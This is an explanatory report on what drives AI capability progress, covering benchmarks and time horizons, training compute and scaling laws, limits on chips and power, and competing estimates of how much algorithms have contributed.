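# What Drives AI Development, and What Researchers Still Do Not Know About It

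## The inputs to AI progress and the forces behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that normally requires human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. These systems have improved quickly since about 2012. Researchers usually attribute the improvement to a few inputs (computing power, better algorithms, data and skilled staff) and to the forces that lead companies and governments to pay for them. They agree on most of this list but disagree about how much each item contributes. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the size of each contribution, because some items could run short sooner than others.

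"Progress" here means growth in capability, or what an AI system can do. Sales, user numbers and benefits to society are separate, and capability can grow for some time before any of them change. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date and the companies that build them. In late 2026, it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Measuring capability

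The basic tool for measuring AI capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once every good model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, its scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, comparing their scores shows which is harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. A point on that scale has no everyday meaning, but differences between scores are informative. According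 to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The other common yardstick is human working time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Task length here means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. The system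 usually finishes the tasks it gets right several times faster than a person.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with guidance from over 100 experts, gave a doubling time of about seven months, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months. The estimate depends on the starting date because growth has been faster among recent models. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Both measures still rely largely on work that a computer can grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that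 even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Making a language model

Most frontier systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model contains a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, without anyone writing rules of grammar or chemistry into the network.

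Developers start by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates and junk, and adjusting the mix of topics and languages. They then pre-train the network, which is the first and most general stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the network predicts the next fragment of a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

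A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training a standard network takes about six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text it reads. A network with one trillion weights that reads 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Before a run of that size, developers train small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

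A pre-trained model can continue text well, but it follows instructions badly. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, adapts the model to specific tasks. Developers train it on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good attempts. Training then adjusts its weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward. In other areas, the judgments must come from people or from another model trained on people's judgments, which is one reason post-training takes so much human labor.

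Running a trained model also takes computing power, known as inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help on hard problems, so the same trained model can be more or less capable depending on how much inference compute the user is willing to pay for.

Researchers are involved in every stage. They choose the network's design, the mix of data and the reward. Theory rarely settles these choices, so they train two small models that differ in one respect and see which does better. The compute used for these trials, for generating data and for models that are never released is called experimental compute, to distinguish it from the compute used for the final training run of a released model. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute,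 although public discussion tends to focus on the final run.

### The standard account and what it leaves out

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues attribute progress at the frontier to three inputs: compute, algorithmic advances and data. This has become the standard short explanation. More compute lets developers train larger models on larger datasets and run them for longer on each question. Better algorithms get more performance from the same compute and occasionally make something new possible. Their example is GPT-5, which beats its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Both the amount and the quality of data matter. All three inputs have grown severalfold a year.

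This describes what goes into a training run well, but its categories overlap. Training the same network on more text takes more compute, as the six-FLOP calculation above shows, so growth in data is partly growth in compute. Better data also saves training compute, as a better algorithm does, so Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups the two. Algorithmic progress, in the narrow sense, covers changes in model design and training method that reach the same capability with less training compute. Software progress covers every such saving, whether from algorithms or data. Many researchers use the two phrases interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion when they compare estimates.

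The list of three also omits researchers. Bengio and colleagues count specialized labor among the things a developer has to pay for, but the list includes researchers' work only implicitly, under "algorithmic advances".

The larger omission is that the three-input list does not explain why the inputs grow. Training compute grew fivefold in one year and again the next because people decided to buy that much more. Bengio and colleagues touch on the reason when they note that companies have announced more than $100 billion of data center investment "in expectation of future gains", but they do not include it in the list.

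### Forces that supply the inputs

Compute, data, algorithms and researchers' work are direct inputs to AI progress. Changing one of them while holding the others fixed produces a different model. Revenue, investment, rivalry, universities and governments are forces that affect a model only by changing the supply of these inputs. For example, an extra billion dollars doesn't improve a company's models until the company spends it on chips, data or salaries.

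Revenue from customers pays for some of the inputs, and investors cover much of the rest. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at $285.88 billion in 2025. Rivalry also affects spending, since a company that expects a competitor to release a better model soon may spend more than its own sales would justify. Universities supply trained people and published ideas. Governments pay for research and buy AI products, but they can also restrict inputs, for instance by limiting chip exports.

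Failing to separate the inputs from the forces behind them leads to double counting. It makes no sense to credit half of progress to compute and a third to investment if the investment paid for the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists investment alongside compute, hardware performance and software efficiency, which is harmless in a dashboard but would be a mistake in calculating how much each contributed to progress.

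Suppose an AI company raises $10 billion and spends most of it on chips and the buildings to house them, and a smaller part on staff. The staff use some of the chips to run thousands of small trials, keep the few changes that work, and combine them in a large training run. The new model can do tasks the old one did badly, so customers buy more of it. Revenue rises, investors notice, and the company raises $30 billion.

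The loop is slow in places. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a company must commit to the chips on the basis of expected revenue, long before it has the customers who will pay for them. The loop can also break. The trials may turn up nothing useful, or the better model may not sell. A competitor may catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, and then the company that paid for the research earns less from it than it planned. An increasingly important shortcut is for a company to use its new model to do the research itself, without waiting for any customer.

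### From university departments to company laboratories

This kind of funding is recent. For decades, neural networks were a minority interest in university departments that relied largely on public grants. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to recognize objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. An ordinary university department could have obtained all the inputs. Academics ran the contest and had assembled its data, about 1.2 million labeled training images in 1,000 categories, and the network trained for under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

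Companies responded by hiring researchers. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook recruited Yann LeCun of New York University to lead its own laboratory. In 2017 a team made up mostly of Google employees published the transformer, the network design used in most of today's language models. After that the main obstacle was cost. OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit, created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital and took $1 billion from Microsoft the same year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few research grants come close to that, and companies now build nearly all frontier models.

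### Putting numbers on the inputs

To say how much an input matters, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. For a factory the inputs might be machines and workers. For an AI company's research they might be experimental compute, C, and researchers, L, with an output of useful findings, R. Take a made-up case:

R = C^0.6 × L^0.4

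If the company doubles its compute and keeps the same staff, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If it doubles its staff and keeps the same compute, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Doubling both doubles the output. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in an input, so one percent more compute yields about 0.6 percent more findings.

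This formula assumes that more of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. The opposite extreme is a formula in which each researcher needs a fixed number of chips to get anything done, so doubling a company's staff without buying more chips adds nothing. If compute and staff have always grown together, both formulas can fit the past data quite well but give very different forecasts for a future in which only one input grows.

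Effective compute combines hardware and software by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained through software progress. If a company trains a new model with 10 times the compute of its old one, and better methods and data have made each FLOP three times as effective, effective compute has grown 30-fold. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and data on 30 times the old compute.

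For a single innovation, the corresponding figure is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. A method that reaches the old error with half the FLOP has a gain of 2. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of training compute. One might have a gain of 1.1 in a small trial and 3 in a frontier run. If the threefold efficiency in the example appears only because the company also used 10 times the compute, multiplying the two factors no longer cleanly separates the contribution of software from that of hardware.

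Research improves software efficiency, and the return to research measures how much improvement a given effort produces. It is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 20 percent a year and efficiency by 30 percent, the return is 1.5. If effort has to grow by 60 percent to get the same 30 percent, the return is 0.5, and research effort must grow faster than software efficiency.

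## Computing power

Training compute is the input that researchers can measure best, and it has the clearest link to a model's error. More compute allows a larger network and more training text, since the compute required grows with both under the six-FLOP rule. A network with more weights can capture finer patterns in language. More text gives the network more examples of rare patterns and gives the training algorithm more chances to adjust the weights, so they end up closer to their best values.

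### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how error changes with compute by training networks of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. They measured error as "loss", which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower is better. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or roughly 0.89, provided the developer picks the right size of network.

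The better-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, used in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from the data.

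Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. This is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test it. Kaplan's team had earlier advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. They had judged short training runs by intermediate results from longer ones, which made the short runs look worse than they were and skewed the advice toward large networks. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

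The original fit had a flaw of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected fit, which does support a ratio near 20, is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

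Applying the corrected formula to the two models shows where Gopher did worse. The last row is for Chinchilla with ten times the compute, split equally between model size and training text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
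| Chinchilla with 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Increasing compute tenfold removes a third of the avoidable loss but under 3 percent of the total loss. The next tenfold increase removes a third of the avoidable loss that remains. Small changes in average loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do, because most fragments of text are easy to predict and the gains may come on the hard ones.

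Developers now fit their own scaling laws to their own data, and many deliberately ignore Chinchilla's 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters. The ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling formulas as local fits whose slope can change from one setting to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The broad relationship between compute and loss has held up well, but precise forecasts for runs several orders of magnitude larger deserve little trust.

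### Growth in compute and its cost

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The growth has come from using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones.

Better chips explain the smaller part of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, spending per run has to grow about 3.4-fold (5/1.49). On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets for the rest. At this pace, a company that spends $100 million on a run today would spend about $13 billion on one in four years.

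The two rates cover different periods, so 3.4 is a rough figure. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using the low and high ends of the interval for compute growth gives a range of 2.7 to 4 times a year, which includes Epoch AI's own estimate for the growth of training costs, 3.5 times a year.

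### How much of the progress came from compute

Loss in a laboratory experiment is one thing, and the record of real models is another. The most detailed attempt to divide up that record comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

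ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The score y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which avoids a problem with raw percentages: going from 90 to 95 percent is much harder than going from 50 to 55. β₀ is a constant. The other terms on the right are the four components of a model's performance:

- β_c log₁₀(C) is the effect of scaling, where C is training compute.
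- δ_t is shared progress, a bonus that every model from the same period receives. The sample has three periods of just under a year each.
- ν_j is the "secret sauce", a bonus for all the models of one company.
- ε is whatever remains, and is specific to the single model.

The fitted value of β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The other terms can be converted into compute in the same way. With the same compute, models from the last period score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first. Shared progress over about two years was thus equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, since 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5. Some differences between companies were larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company,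 models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so a 5,000-fold increase adds 3.7 × 0.789, or 2.9. The 7.5-fold gain from shared progress adds 0.875 × 0.789, or 0.7, about a quarter as much. Llama 2 70B scored 30 percent. Adding the compute alone would raise its score to 89 percent, while adding the shared progress alone would raise it to 46 percent. GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's models usually did.

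### How well the estimate holds up

The four-to-one result depends on the 5,000-fold figure, which in turn depends on how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published that number. Mertens and colleagues took their numbers for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates them, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

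With Epoch AI's figure, compute rose about 80-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. That increase adds 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress, so compute's lead over shared progress shrinks to about two to one. Epoch AI's figure is also a guess. It appears to come from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and a little circular when the aim is to explain scores.

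The comparison between compute and shared progress also depends on how much each tenfold increase in compute adds. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, the ones most like frontier models. In that group, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.799, as much as a 51-fold increase in compute. A 5,000-fold increase in compute then adds only about twice as much as shared progress, and an 80-fold increase adds roughly the same amount.

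They also ran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and compute still came first, by 1.5 to 0.7. This check is weaker than it looks, because its top model is DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP omits DeepSeek V3. The omission is probably because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the weights in use, and 10^25.8 only if all 671 billion are counted. On the lower figure, compute rose about fourfold from Llama 2 70B, which accounts for 0.5 in log-odds, less than shared progress. Correcting the data would also change the fitted slope, so none of these recalculations is a proper replacement for the original, but the 80 to 90 percent figure is clearly fragile.

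The equation also treats an efficiency gain as the same multiple at every scale, so it would miss innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Mertens and colleagues looked for a change in slope over time and found a small increase, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Efficiency matters much more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that part of such savings can come from distilling a larger model, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

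The sample also ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover their inference compute. When Mertens and colleagues included those ten, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Nearly all reasoning models now in use came out after the sample ended.

### Better models without larger training runs

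After 2023, the largest training runs no longer reliably produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing about 5 times a year, but some produced mediocre models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat competitors that had used less compute. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* another such increase would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, but OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

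Progress in AI capabilities did not slow to match. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, the record at the time. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation.

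The relative costs of pre-training and post-training explain how this was possible. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so a developer could triple its post-training with little effect on the total cost. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model could reach similar performance with the same $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training.

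This is strong evidence against the idea that every gain in capability needs a larger final run. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general, because the companies' total compute was growing quickly while the final run, which the scaling laws describe, took a smaller share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, probably much of it to experiments, and the other half went to serving users.

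The pause in final runs may also have been temporary. Post-training took little compute to scale at first because it started so small, but at one estimated rate of growth, tenfold every four months, it would soon have made up most of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start rising again within about a year. It is hard to say whether it has, since the leading companies do not publish the figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is one writer's guess, but it would be well above the figure for Grok 4.

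### Physical limits on further growth

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than frontier training compute has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If training runs grow 5 times a year and the world's chips only 2.5 times, the largest run's share of those chips doubles every year, unless runs also get longer. If the largest run used 2 percent of the chips in one year, the largest run five years later would need 64 percent. Supply can still jump, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the chips Broadcom makes with Google and ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

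Longer training runs can make up some of the difference, but only temporarily. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs longer than roughly nine months don't make sense, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods can finish first with a better model. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

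The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days, so much larger runs are possible today. But if the largest runs grow fivefold each year from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, the one due in mid-2027 would occupy all of Colossus 2 for eight months, close to the longest run that makes sense.

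Epoch AI expects no data center to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, which eases the limit on any single site but does not increase the total number of chips.

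OpenAI's electrical capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares the 2025 figure to the consumption of 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over those two years and its electrical capacity more than ninefold, so better chips saved less than half of the electricity the growth would otherwise have required. By January 2026, AI data centers worldwide had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak use, according to Epoch AI.

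Money cannot remove these limits quickly. If construction takes 2.1 years, a company that starts building a gigawatt-scale data center in December 2026 will be able to use it in early 2029. Until then, a larger budget mostly helps the company outbid others for chips already in production and sites already under construction.

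## Better algorithms and how their contribution is measured

Between 2012 and 2023, researchers changed almost every part of a language model. The biggest change was replacing the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. Researchers also found better ways to mark word order, keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and decide how far each training step should move the weights. They can't count these improvements the way Epoch AI counts chips, so they measure them by how much compute they save.

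### Calculating a compute-equivalent gain

To find a compute-equivalent gain, researchers train a model with and without an innovation and compare the compute that each version needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for several components of a small transformer with 3.6 million weights:

1. They chose a loss that every version of the model could reach, in this case 5.3.
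2. They trained the modern version at several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), kept the best run, and noted how many FLOP it took to reach 5.3.
3. They swapped one component for an older alternative, tuned the learning rate again, and noted the FLOP for the altered version.
4. They divided the altered version's FLOP by the modern version's.

Suppose the modern version, which marks word order with rotary encoding, reaches 5.3 after 1.00 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a version that uses the original transformer's method reaches it after 1.44 × 10¹⁵. Rotary encoding then has a gain of 1.44, the figure Gundlach and colleagues found.

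Tuning makes it hard to measure how much a new algorithm helps, because a badly tuned old method wastes compute and makes the new one look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW, the usual training algorithm, over plain stochastic gradient descent, but other researchers have found settings that let stochastic gradient descent nearly match AdamW.

### Following a fixed capability over time

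Estimating a yearly rate requires data from many models. The simpler method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute that has reached it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method for image recognition, rebuilding 15 published networks. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

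The result depends heavily on the performance level chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. If the level is low, algorithms look unimportant, because early developers could have reached it just by adding compute. Algorithms get nearly all the credit when the level is so high that an early design might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a threefold reduction each year. For 88 percent, the halving time was 0.67 months, which would be a reduction of about 250,000-fold over a year.

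Language models have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sorts models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, tracks the models that used less compute than any before them. The yearly saving ranges from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. Each band holds only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual pair can distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold saving if that rate held for a year.

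The same method produced the highest of the serious estimates, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Catch-up" means matching what an earlier model could do. Distillation makes that possible with little compute and no new training method, so this rate may be a poor measure of how fast the frontier is advancing.

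### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit one equation to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the Chinchilla formula. Leaving out their adjustments for different test texts, the equation is

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−ht)

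N is again the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The rates g and h describe how fast each source of error shrinks when N and D stay the same. The constant E is missing because it could not be estimated reliably from the data.

N would have to grow by a factor of e^(g/α) to cut the error as much as a year of progress does. The fitted values g = 0.004 and α = 0.068 give an exponent of 0.06. For training text, h = 0.036 and β = 0.040 give 0.90. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the exponents add up to 0.96, and a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^0.96, or 2.6. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which people usually round to a threefold improvement a year. The combined rate differs reliably from zero, but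 neither g nor h does on its own.

Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58 percent of the combined gain. They also calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. By that measure, compute accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and the share from algorithms shrinks over time, from 41 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to 7 percent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

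Algorithms and compute improved together, and a regression has trouble telling two such trends apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by first measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. Its equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. The families disagree, though. Llama 2's slope implies 4-fold and Llama 3.1's implies 20-fold, and the authors could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute.

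Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. Within two model families, they found that one percent more training compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 0.45 percent. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months. After accounting for growth in training compute, they attributed the remaining growth, about 3.5-fold a year, to better algorithms.

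The most recent figure is a judgment based on all of these. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gave a best guess of 10-fold a year in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical starting point) | Statistical model, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
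| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Fixed capability, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 20× overall guess | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others), 2025 | Statistical model, slope from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Same | Simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same | Fixed capability | 10× median | 2× to 400× (full range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon, slope from two families | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
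| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess), 2026 | Judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The wide interval for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data. The halving times in the original paper translate into a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

Over five years, a threefold yearly saving compounds to 243-fold, and a tenfold saving to 100,000-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, software accounts for 41 percent of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) if it improves threefold a year, and 59 percent if it improves tenfold. The estimates are therefore too far apart to show whether software or hardware has contributed more.

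### Differences between developers

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date, but the company effects that Mertens and colleagues measured show that some are far ahead. If a developer's skill were unrelated to the size of its training runs, these differences would only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that skill and run size are probably related, because developers see how good their algorithms are in small trials before they decide how large a run to pay for.

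The bias can go in either direction. If the most skilled developers also use the most data, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole improvement to data. It therefore overstates the effect of data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If skilled developers instead use less data, because a small training run is enough to beat their competitors, the regression understates the effect of data and the estimate comes out too high.

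To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study but invented differences in skill. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45 percent a year. When skill and data had a correlation of 0.5, the regression gave 16.5 percent, and when the correlation was −0.5, it gave 93 percent. The exact numbers depend on how much skill varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

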